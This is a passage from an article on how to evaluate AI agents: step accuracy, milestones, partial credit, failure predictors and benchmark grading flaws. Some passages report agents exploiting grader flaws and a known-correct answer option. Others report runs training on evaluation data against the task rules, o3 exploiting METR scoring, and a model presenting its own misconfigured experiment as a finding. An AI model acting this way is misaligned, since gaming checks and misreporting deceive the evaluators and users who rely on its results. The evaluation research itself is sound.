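|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 56.6% | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 57.4% | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| GUI-Owl 7B | 61.3% | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| UI-Genie 7B | 64.2% | 1.6% | 39.0% |

The model with the lowest action accuracy completed the most tasks. Most failures came from errors in two actions, opening the right app and declaring the task finished. Each happens once per task, so an error in either lowers action accuracy only slightly, but it always makes the task fail. Im and colleagues suggest that the models saw too few examples of these actions in training.

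Another possible cause is a mismatch between how the models usually act and what the benchmark accepts. In the data that Qu and colleagues used, GUI-Owl-7B completed 66.4% of the live AndroidWorld tasks, so it can evidently open apps and finish tasks. If a model opens an app in a way the benchmark does not accept, this difference in convention will look like a complete inability to do the task.

The choice of steps to count therefore has a large effect. Qu and colleagues leave the app-opening step out of two of their five benchmarks, following earlier work, partly because some models have no such action. This is fairer to those models, but it can hide a failure that would matter in use. An evaluator could give critical steps more weight, but would first have to identify them, which is also a problem with milestones.

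### Mistakes that the agent repairs

An offline task success rate counts any mismatch as a failure, but a live agent can open the wrong page, notice and go back. Offline tests therefore underrate agents that correct their mistakes well, and can't distinguish them from agents that don't.

Shahnovsky and Dror tried to measure recovery in live trials by counting how often an agent that had departed from the human path later matched one of the next human steps. On average, the step-by-step agent did so after 36% of departures and the plan-ahead agent after 31%. These percentages don't measure how often agents repair mistakes, because a departure may be a valid detour that needs no repair and may never return to the human path.

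*OpenCUA* (2025), a project on agents that operate desktop computers, reports a clear positive correlation between offline step scores and live task success when agents have at most 15 steps. Its offline test has 100 tasks and accepts several actions as correct at each step. The researchers expected the two scores to agree under a tight step limit because agents have little chance to recover from mistakes. The same reasoning suggests that the correlation would be weaker with a higher limit.

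The difference could be large in long trials. In the recovery model described earlier, agents with the same error rate per step had very different results after 100 steps.

### What step scores are good for

Step scores are easy to compute and repeat. AndroidWorld needed more than 17,000 lines of code to check the final states of its 116 tasks, and Im and colleagues found live testing about five times slower than offline testing. App updates, advertisements and pop-ups can also change a live test between runs, while the recorded screens used in offline tests stay the same.

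Step scores are also statistically precise. If steps were independent, an 80% score on MobiBench's 4,173 screens would have a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points, compared with about ±4.3 points for a success rate near 50% on its 508 tasks. Steps from the same task are correlated, so the real advantage is smaller. This precision also doesn't reduce the error of about 6 points in predicting live success from the step score.

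Step scores are most useful for finding out what an agent gets wrong. Im and colleagues added a component that reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it. Task success with GPT-4.1 fell from 42.7% to 38.2% because, according to the step records, the reviewer led the agent to correct 80 wrong actions but also to replace 127 correct ones. Qu and colleagues examined 108 cases in which a model's action contradicted its own reasoning. The model chose the wrong type of action in 61% of them, and the right type but the wrong target in 37%. These faults need different fixes, but a pass-or-fail score could not have distinguished them.

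Step scores can also separate strong agents from weak ones. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, the three models that completed about two thirds of the live tasks all had higher step scores than the three that completed 13% to 52%. But step scores did not reliably predict the order within each group. The three strong models were within about 1 point of each other on live tasks but almost 9 points apart on step scores. Among the weaker three, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking had the lowest step score (54.5%) but completed 52.0% of the live tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a step score of 56.7% and completed 13.0%.

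A team can therefore use step scores to discard agents that score far below the others and to find faults in the rest. It should still compare the remaining agents in live trials, because a gain of a few points in step accuracy does not show that one agent completes more tasks than another.

All of this evidence comes from short tasks. The recordings average 5.5 steps in AndroidControl, 15.3 in GUI Odyssey and about 17.6 in OpenCUA's data, and the WebArena agents took 15 to 20 steps. The correlations would probably be weaker for trajectories of hundreds of steps, because longer tasks usually allow more valid routes, give agents more time to drift from any recording, and leave more chances to correct mistakes. Even if steps were independent and agents never corrected mistakes, a small error in the per-step success rate p would become a large error in the predicted task success rate, p^N. In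 open-ended work such as a long software project, two competent people might share so few steps that a single recording would be almost useless as a standard.

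## Do milestones, partial credit or model judges predict success better?

A milestone is an intermediate state that an evaluator can check, such as a program that compiles or an account that exists. Unlike a step score, it gives credit for any sequence of actions that reaches that state. It is still a proxy for success, because an agent can pass many milestones and fail the task, or complete the task some other way.

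### Multiplying the chances of each stage

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues proposed the milestone method in 2024 to estimate success rates too low to measure with full trials. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works. The evaluator divides the task into stages that each end at a milestone, then runs separate trials of each stage from a state in which the earlier stages are complete. The estimated success rate is

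P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone from the first.

Suppose a task has three stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. Its success rate is 0.1%, so it succeeds once per 1,000 full trials on average, and 100 full trials have a 90% chance of producing no successes. But 100 trials of each stage produce about ten passes per stage, which is enough to estimate the success rate as 0.1% with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Matching that precision would take about 3,400 full trials. Even if every failed trial stopped at the stage where it failed, that would be about 12 times as much work as the 300 stage trials.

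Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They chose tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the previous one, which should favor the method. They ran 100 full trials of each task and 100 trials of each stage. The method's 97.5% interval contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks when a full trial counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, as is usual in practice, the estimates were consistently too low, and the interval missed the measured rate for seven tasks.

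The estimates are too low because agents can succeed without following the evaluator's plan. The formula counts only the chance that an agent finishes by passing every milestone in order, and leaves out the chance that it finishes in some other way. If the agent in the example also finishes 0.4% of trials by a route that skips the second milestone, its true success rate is 0.5%, but the estimate is still 0.1%. More trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The error is probably larger in open-ended work. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where any fixed order of fixes would be artificial.

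The formula also assumes that the agent's chance of success from a milestone doesn't depend on how it got there. Path dependence can make this false. Suppose half of the trials that pass the second milestone leave tidy code, from which the agent finishes 18% of the time, and half leave messy code, from which it finishes 2% of the time. The correct rate for the last stage is 10%. If the evaluator starts every last-stage trial from a tidy solution written by a person, the measured rate is 18%, and the estimate for the whole task is almost twice as high as it should be. Højmark and colleagues instead started later stages from the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier ones, which avoids this error on average. But when only ten attempts pass a stage, every later trial starts from one of those ten states, so the estimate is less certain than the simple calculation suggests.

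For tasks where agents can't pass even the milestones, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes several possible actions, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

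This factor is at most 1/2, even if the expert accepts the model's first choice. An agent that always completes a ten-step task without help would therefore get an estimated success rate of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and each further step would halve the estimate. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were too low for every task and had little correlation with the actual success rates. The method can still reveal rare behavior that ordinary trials would miss, but an expert must read several options at every step.

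Both tests used models from 2024. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods that physicists and chemists use to study rare events. In weighted ensemble sampling, for example, the evaluator copies the trials that have progressed furthest and divides each trial's weight among its copies. This puts more effort into promising trials without requiring every success to follow the same route.

Results from newer web agents allow a rough check of the multiplication. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues built WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, where trajectories averaged 19 to 35 interface actions. They recorded whether the agent had found the right item, such as a product or message, before it first took a final action like placing an order, and how often agents that had found it went on to complete the task.

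| Agent | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it | Product of the two | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 43.6% | 55.7% | 24.3% | 31.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 55.6% | 24.2% | 31.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 46.3% | 50.6% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.1% | 73.7% | 48.7% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI CUA | 87.7% | 86.2% | 75.6% | 82.2% |

The product is 7 to 9 points too low for every agent. One likely reason is that an agent can act on the wrong item, then notice and correct the mistake. Such a trial fails the check for the right item but can still succeed. Averaging may also contribute. If the published rates are averages over websites, multiplying them does not give the average of each website's product.

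### More credit, fewer finished tasks

Partial credit gives an agent points for the parts of a task it completes. In Khanal and colleagues' study of 396 tasks, each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and a trial's score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completes. One task is to fix a program that makes too many database queries. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the number of queries earns 0.35, and keeping the data intact earns 0.20. Passing the tests earns the remaining 0.20, so an agent can score 0.80 without passing them.

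Suppose two agents attempt this task ten times each. Agent A always completes the first three subtasks but passes the tests only twice. Agent B completes every subtask in six trials, but in the other four it finds the cause and gets no further.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with every subtask complete | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average partial credit | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Agent A gets more credit but completes a third as many tasks as Agent B. Agent B would score higher if the tests had a weight above about 0.41 and the other weights were reduced in proportion.

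Khanal and colleagues argue that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks is better than one that completes one, even though both fail the task. This is reasonable when a person can finish the work, and it lets an evaluator distinguish agents on tasks that none of them completes. But a user who needs a working program would choose the agent that completes more tasks, even if it earns less partial credit. An evaluator should therefore report the completion rate, the partial credit and the weight given to each subtask.

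### Did the trial reach the part that matters?

Checkpoints can show whether a failed trial tested the ability it was meant to test. One of the simulated computer-security tasks in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can reuse information it found earlier. The agent must find a randomly generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other required actions, and then use the value.

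Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 5 of 15 trials, mostly because it didn't find the value it was supposed to remember. It found the value in six trials and completed five of those. That is weak evidence of a good memory, since the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. A larger experiment on the version with eight intermediate actions gave much stronger evidence, with the agent completing 205 of the 210 trials in which it found the value.

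Another task was meant to compare how agents respond when an action gives an unclear result once and when it does so repeatedly. In 20 trials, no agent saw a second unclear result, because the agents switched to another approach after the first. They completed 18 of the 20 trials, so you could not tell from the success rate that the intended comparison had not taken place.

Evaluators who want to measure one ability should therefore report how many trials reached the checkpoint where the agent needed it, and how many of those succeeded. The success rate after the checkpoint can be misleading when comparing agents. If a weaker agent reaches the checkpoint only on easy tasks and a stronger one also reaches it on hard tasks, the weaker agent can have the higher rate.

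### Locating the decisive error

WebStep can also show where a failed trajectory departed from a successful one. Each website runs on a model that records every meaningful state, such as the current page, the search filters and what the agent has seen. Chung and colleagues compared failed and successful trajectories on the same task, found the last state they shared, and looked at what each agent did next.

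They sorted these departures by whether the failed agent took a wrong turn, acted too early, or carried on when it should have taken the final action. When agents took a wrong turn, their first different action was usually to open an item's page, except for UI-TARS, which searched almost as often. When GUI-Owl carried on too long, 65% of its extra actions were changes to search filters. When agents acted too early, the step that four of the five most often skipped was opening an item's page to check its details. Developers can use these patterns to decide what to work on, which they can't do with the success rate alone.

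However, as with the two Paginator attempts, the point where trajectories diverge is not necessarily where the failed one went wrong. WebStep's websites always respond to the same action in the same way, so an experimenter could check this by restarting the agent from the shared state many times with each of the two actions.

Different definitions also pick out different errors. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to the failure in each failed trajectory. In 88 of these trajectories, people had already labeled the decisive error, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two choices were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Agreement was 66% in a set of short trajectories (median 9 steps) and 45% in a set with a median of 33 steps. It would probably be lower in trajectories of hundreds of steps.

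### Why predictions of failure look better than they are

A program that could predict early on that a trial would fail would save a lot of money. Published predictors seem to come close, with AUROC scores of 0.85 to 0.94. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the flight-delay study. Here it is the chance that a failed trial gets a higher predicted risk than a successful one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

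*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can get such a score without looking at the trial. In its example, one agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor gives every trial of the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every trial of the hard task a 90% risk. Pairing each of the ten failed trials with each of the ten successful ones makes 100 pairs.

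| Failed trial | Successful trial | Pairs | Does the failed trial have the higher risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | yes |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | no |
| Same task | Same task | 18 | tied |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. But the predictor doesn't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same task, so its AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5.

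With more tasks, pairs from the same task become a tiny share of the total. If that share is w, then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

In a set of 500 tasks with ten trials each, the within-task score had a weight (w) of about 0.0007 in the pooled score. Raising the within-task score from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would directly add only about 0.0003 to the pooled score.

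Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated both scores for about 80,000 coding trajectories by three Llama 3 models. The table compares a predictor that uses only each model's failure rate on each task with one that uses the beginning of the trajectory. A turn here is one message from the agent.

| What the predictor knows | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of that model on that task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
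| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that ignored the current trial had by far the best pooled score. Predictions within a task improved as the trial went on, but they were still poor after 20 turns and were worse for stronger agents. For the newer Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 over the first 20 turns. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest.

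The result holds across several predictors. EarlyEval, the early-stopping method described earlier, had a pooled score of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, when it could judge only the task. After five steps, its within-task score was between 0.45 and 0.52 on the Qwen trajectories. Predictors based on the model's internal activations averaged about 0.51. A weak signal is still possible, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that their test of activations on one model would have missed a true score below about 0.55.

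Some published scores also benefit from information that is not available during a trial. Using the first 25% of a trajectory as a predictor's input requires knowing the trajectory's final length, which is related to failure. In a reconstruction of one published method, this approach scored 0.63, compared with 0.57 when the predictor was given about the same number of turns without the final length.

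Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful for deciding where to spend tokens. In a simulation that replayed recorded trials of 500 tasks, a policy that favored tasks likely to be solved with few tokens completed 162 tasks with two million tokens, compared with 53 when the tasks were taken in turn. But the policy was given each task's average token use in advance, so a team facing new tasks would gain less. Stopping unpromising trials did not help. On a different model's trials, it would have helped only with a within-task score of about 0.84 to 0.93, far above any early predictor's score.

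These predictors can't show which agent is better in an A/B comparison on shared tasks, because a prediction that depends only on the task is the same for both agents.

### Precise measures and valid measures

Measures of an agent's behavior can be much less noisy than its success rate. Zeng and colleagues measured how many of the commands an agent uses to check its own work, such as running a test after an edit, produce output that would let the agent see a failure. A command that discards error messages, for example, can hide one. For eight versions of an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the noise variance of this share was 13 to 57 times lower than that of the pass-or-fail result, or about 4 to 8 times lower in standard deviations.

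A measure with low noise is precise, but it is a valid proxy for success only if it also changes when the success rate changes. An agent can run clear checks and still solve the wrong problem. Zeng and colleagues warn that an agent that passes more checks does not necessarily solve more tasks, and they recommend using the checks for diagnosis rather than for choosing between agents.

The number of trials needed to detect a change depends on how much the measure moves as well as how noisy it is. For the unmodified agent, the variance per trial was 0.073 for the pass-or-fail result and 0.0013 for the behavioral check. By the formula n ≈ 16 sd²/Δ², detecting a 5-point change in the pass-or-fail result takes about 467 trials per arm, while detecting a 5-point change in the check takes about 9. But if a modification that raises the success rate by 5 points raises the check by only half a point,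 the check needs about 830 trials per arm and is the worse measure.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how often agents ran a test immediately after changing a file. One method for improving agents raised this rate by 8.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and another lowered it by 18.0 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. The increase was 2.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence if it was the largest of several changes. The decrease was 4.2 standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. Neither method detectably changed the success rate. Success may have changed too little to detect, or the amount of testing may not have mattered for these tasks.

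### How to test a proxy

A proxy should be tested for the decision it will support. If a team will use it to rank agents, the test is whether agents with higher proxy scores complete more tasks. In the WebStep results, the rate of completing a task after finding the right item has a correlation of 0.98 with the success rate across five agents. The correlation is high partly because that rate is part of the success rate, and partly because two agents are far better than the rest. The other three have success rates of 31% to 33%, and among them UI-TARS has the highest success rate but the lowest completion rate after finding the item. These differences in success are small enough to be chance, but as with step scores, a high correlation across very different agents doesn't help much in choosing between similar ones. The test should include agents as close in ability as those the team will later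 compare.

If the team wants to stop trials early or choose the best of several attempts, the proxy has to distinguish good and bad trials of the same task. The team can test this by running one agent repeatedly on tasks it sometimes solves and checking whether its successful trials have higher proxy scores than its failed ones. For partial credit, the team should leave out the points for the final result, since otherwise successful trials score higher by definition. Model judges need this test too. The judges that Zeng and colleagues tried chose the better of two skills no more often than chance.

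Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about judges. In 70 of the 95 failed trajectories, their annotating model labeled the error as one that an independent judge could have caught by reading evidence the agents had ignored. But nobody ran such a judge, and the sample has no successful trials, so we can't estimate how often it would have raised a false alarm.

A proxy that passes this test can still mislead a team comparing agents, as the share of human steps matched would have with the two WebArena agents.

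Developers who plan to improve an agent by raising its proxy score should test whether a deliberate change to the agent also makes it succeed more often. Otherwise, they may teach it to run more tests without making its code any better. Shao and colleagues tried such a change on their memory task. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find the value because it tried to use the wrong network protocol, so they sent it a message explaining which protocol each service used. In matched trials, they sent a message of the same length with no useful information.

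| Agent and message | Found the value | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral message | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, helpful message | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, neutral message | 98.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, helpful message | 79.1% | 30.8% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, both rates rose by 29.9 points, which is strong evidence that finding the value was the main obstacle. A developer could have used the checkpoint as a proxy for success. The same message made the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the value. More importantly, this model almost always found the value without help but usually failed later, so a developer relying on the checkpoint would have thought the task was nearly solved. A proxy that works for one model therefore needs retesting when the model changes.

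These tests all require full trials with known outcomes, and confirming that a deliberate change raises the success rate takes as many trials as comparing two agents directly. A team with only one comparison to make should therefore use its trials for that comparison. Testing a proxy is worthwhile when the team will use it many times on similar agents and tasks. For trajectories of hundreds of steps, the team should run the tests at that length, because longer trajectories give agents more ways to reach the goal and more time to fail after a checkpoint.

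## Does the final score measure the outcome people want?

Researchers usually judge step scores, milestones and model judges by how well they predict the final grade. That grade is itself a proxy for whether the work is done. A program assigns it by comparing a database with a stored answer or by running tests. If the program checks the wrong thing, more trials make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

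Zeng and colleagues found a grading error in SpreadsheetBench, where agents fill in the cells of a spreadsheet. One released version of the grader read the cells without recalculating the file, so it treated every formula, even a correct one, as an empty cell. With this grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 43.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.3%. Each model attempted 281 tasks 16 times, so the 8-point gap was at least six times its standard error on these tasks. After the researchers repaired the grader, Luna scored 69.4% and DeepSeek 66.9%. The two models may be about equally good, but DeepSeek's earlier lead came entirely from the grading error, and more trials would not have removed it.

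Suppose a grader passes a share s of the attempts that really succeed and a share f of those that really fail. An agent with a true success rate of p then scores sp + f(1 − p). If s and f are the same for both agents, the measured difference between them is

(s − f) × (true difference)

If a grader passes 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones, a 10-point improvement looks like 8 points, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many trials. The better agent still tends to score higher. But if the grader makes more errors on one agent's work, for example because that agent writes more formulas, the worse agent can score higher.

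### Passing failures and failing successes

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that only returned empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of these tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that does nothing can therefore pass these tasks without reading the rules.

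Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt only if the task is complete. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, weak test inputs made scores 31 points too high.

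Benchmark developers may have fixed some of these faults since 2025, but new benchmarks have them too. In October 2026 the research organization Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, rating one "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). There was not enough information for a verdict on four others.

Graders can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders' verdicts with those of experts on 1,302 web agent trajectories. Precision is the share of the attempts a grader passed that the experts also judged successful. Recall is the share of the attempts the experts judged successful that the grader also passed. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes the grader reports for each one the experts found.

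| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| AER-V, a model judge | 67.6% | 71.5% | 106 |
| Simplified judge with GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| NNetNav, a model judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

The rules missed so many successes that an agent with a true success rate of 30% would score about 20%. The model judges made the opposite error, counting failures as successes. AER-V's total is almost right only because its errors cancel out. About a third of the attempts it passed had failed, so it would be a poor way to choose between attempts. These judges used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

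An agent's score depends on the test protocol as well as the grader. OpenAI reported that its web agent Operator succeeded on 87% of WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.6% on a standardized version with 535 tasks. The second figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap of about 18 points.

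The tasks had changed, so the 18-point difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was too high by that much. Akkil and colleagues considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy, such as looking up the 100-meter world record. Even if Operator had passed all of those, leaving them out would only lower 87% to about 85%. The new requirement to complete each task on a named website was probably more important. An agent now fails if it finds a suitable lasagna recipe on any other site. A company that restricts its agents to approved websites would want this rule, but someone who just needs a recipe would not. The human graders agreed with each other 95.9% of the time, which shows that the criteria were clear but not that users would choose them. Emergence AI, the company behind the study, develops its own web agent.

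### Large gains from a single sentence

Grader errors can also make an agent appear to improve. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains reported for methods that improve an agent's prompts or skills, using twelve benchmarks and three models. They picked the sentence or short rule in the improved instructions that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

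For SpreadsheetBench, the sentence was an instruction to write computed values into the cells, never formulas. The table shows four of the benchmarks, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Original agent | Improved agent | Original plus one sentence | Original, repaired grading | Improved, repaired grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty | 35.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
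| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Only a bare whole number counts | 11.5% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| OfficeQA | Instruction to give a bare value is missing | 35.5% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers in other words fail | 51.2% | 57.9% | 63.8% | 83.8% | 89.2% |

On AIME, most of the original agent's apparent failures were correct answers that the grading program could not parse. Fixing the grading reduced the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8 across the eight benchmarks that had a flaw to repair.

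The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the gains were false. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the added rule describes a sensible way to search a room, and the researchers found no flaw in the grading. The gains there, about 11 points, are not included in the fall from 17.6 to 0.8. Agents also kept gains of 5 to 8 points on HotpotQA after the repairs, because they had learned to retrieve better information.

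In other cases the full instructions worked better than one sentence, but only for exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. Some multiple-choice questions in LiveMathematicianBench include an option saying that a stronger result can be proved, and that option was correct whenever it appeared. Luna chose it on 27% of those questions when given a one-sentence rule and on 92% when given a longer skill that repeated the rule and listed the option's usual wordings. The skill raised Luna's score by 36.8 points, but lowered it by 1.2 points on questions without the option.

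A shortcut like this raises the score on many tasks, so the gain shows up even in a noisy evaluation, while a real improvement of 2 or 3 points is easy to miss. An automated search for better scores will therefore tend to find faults in the grader first. A team that sees an unusually large gain should read some of the failed attempts and check the grader before paying for more trials. Most of the benchmarks in the audit consist of short questions, so its figures may not apply to trajectories of hundreds of steps. However, a grader that can't parse an answer will reject it regardless of how long the agent worked.

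### High scores that break the rules

The seven highest scores in the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka came from runs that broke the task's data rules. The scoring was accurate, but it did not take those rules into account. Five runs had trained on the evaluation file, which gave them 100,000 more labeled flights from the same year as the hidden test. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. They also stayed well ahead on flights from the following year, so their programs probably were better at predicting delays.

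The programs from five other runs calculated features from the whole batch of flights being scored, so a flight's predicted risk depended on which others were in the batch. Such a program might be useless to an airline that needs predictions one flight at a time.

Excluding all ten runs barely changed the comparison of average scores: the gap between the best and worst agent went from 0.0098 to 0.0095. The effect can be larger in other tests. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts in METR's tests, and counting those attempts would have put its score well above that of human experts.

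Violations can be hard to spot from scores alone. A simple screen would flag a run if its own evaluation score was much higher than its hidden test score. This screen would have missed two of the runs that trained on evaluation data and excluded two that had followed the rules. The researchers instead traced how each program used the data and read every suspicious case. They recommend preventing violations where possible, for example by letting agents request a score without seeing the labels.

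The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, even the programs that followed the rules kept only a third of their average gain, and 33 of those 446 programs did worse than the starting program, though none had on 2006 flights. Among programs by the same agent and model, the rank correlation between the two years' scores was only 0.38, so the best program for one year was often not the best for the next.

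Even a perfect score on later flights would not have shown that a program could forecast delays. The task description listed the scheduled departure time as one of the eight facts, but the data contained the actual departure time instead, which nobody knows in advance. All the agents had the same data, so this does not affect comparisons between them.

Which program is best also depends on how people will use it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how many problem cases two of the programs would each find among a million cases if 1% were problems. A team that could review only the 5,000 riskiest cases would find 562 problems with the program that had the higher AUC (0.7695) and 603 with the other (0.7471). A team that could review 20,000 would find more with the higher-AUC program, 1,351 compared with 1,287.

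### Would the maintainers merge it?

Software maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's shared code, and passing the tests is only part of what they look for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' decisions about pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

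The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the average share of tasks with an acceptable solution was still 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

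Adjusting for the human acceptance rate adds uncertainty that METR's error bars don't include. METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the models' test-passing changes. The human rate is based on only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. After the adjustment, the share of the models' test-passing changes that would not be merged could therefore be from about 30% to 53%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the models' rate.

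Models with similar test results can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

Each model had one attempt with no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so these results do not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

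Tests can also be too strict, for the same reason that they miss these problems. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote them to check one specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one of those tasks.

A merge is also only a proxy, because merged code may still need fixes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of changes, which could explain some of the gap. Agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes,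 which spared people much of the extra work.

### Benchmark rankings and judged work

A model can lead the benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would not accept. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the organization's standard for employees.

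A single index can also hide differences between models because it averages over different abilities. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Epoch AI's test on real work may be too small to detect such differences. An earlier round had 11 tasks, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

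These percentages give partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that 65% is the share of grading-list items the work satisfied, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its experiment's runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who didn't check the setup might have found the report convincing.

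The choice of tasks also affects the headline result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. If evaluators drop tasks that models can do, a finding that no model meets the standard partly reflects that choice.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure. Human evaluators compare an agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as a success only if the agent's work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent's success rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

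### The limits of human grading

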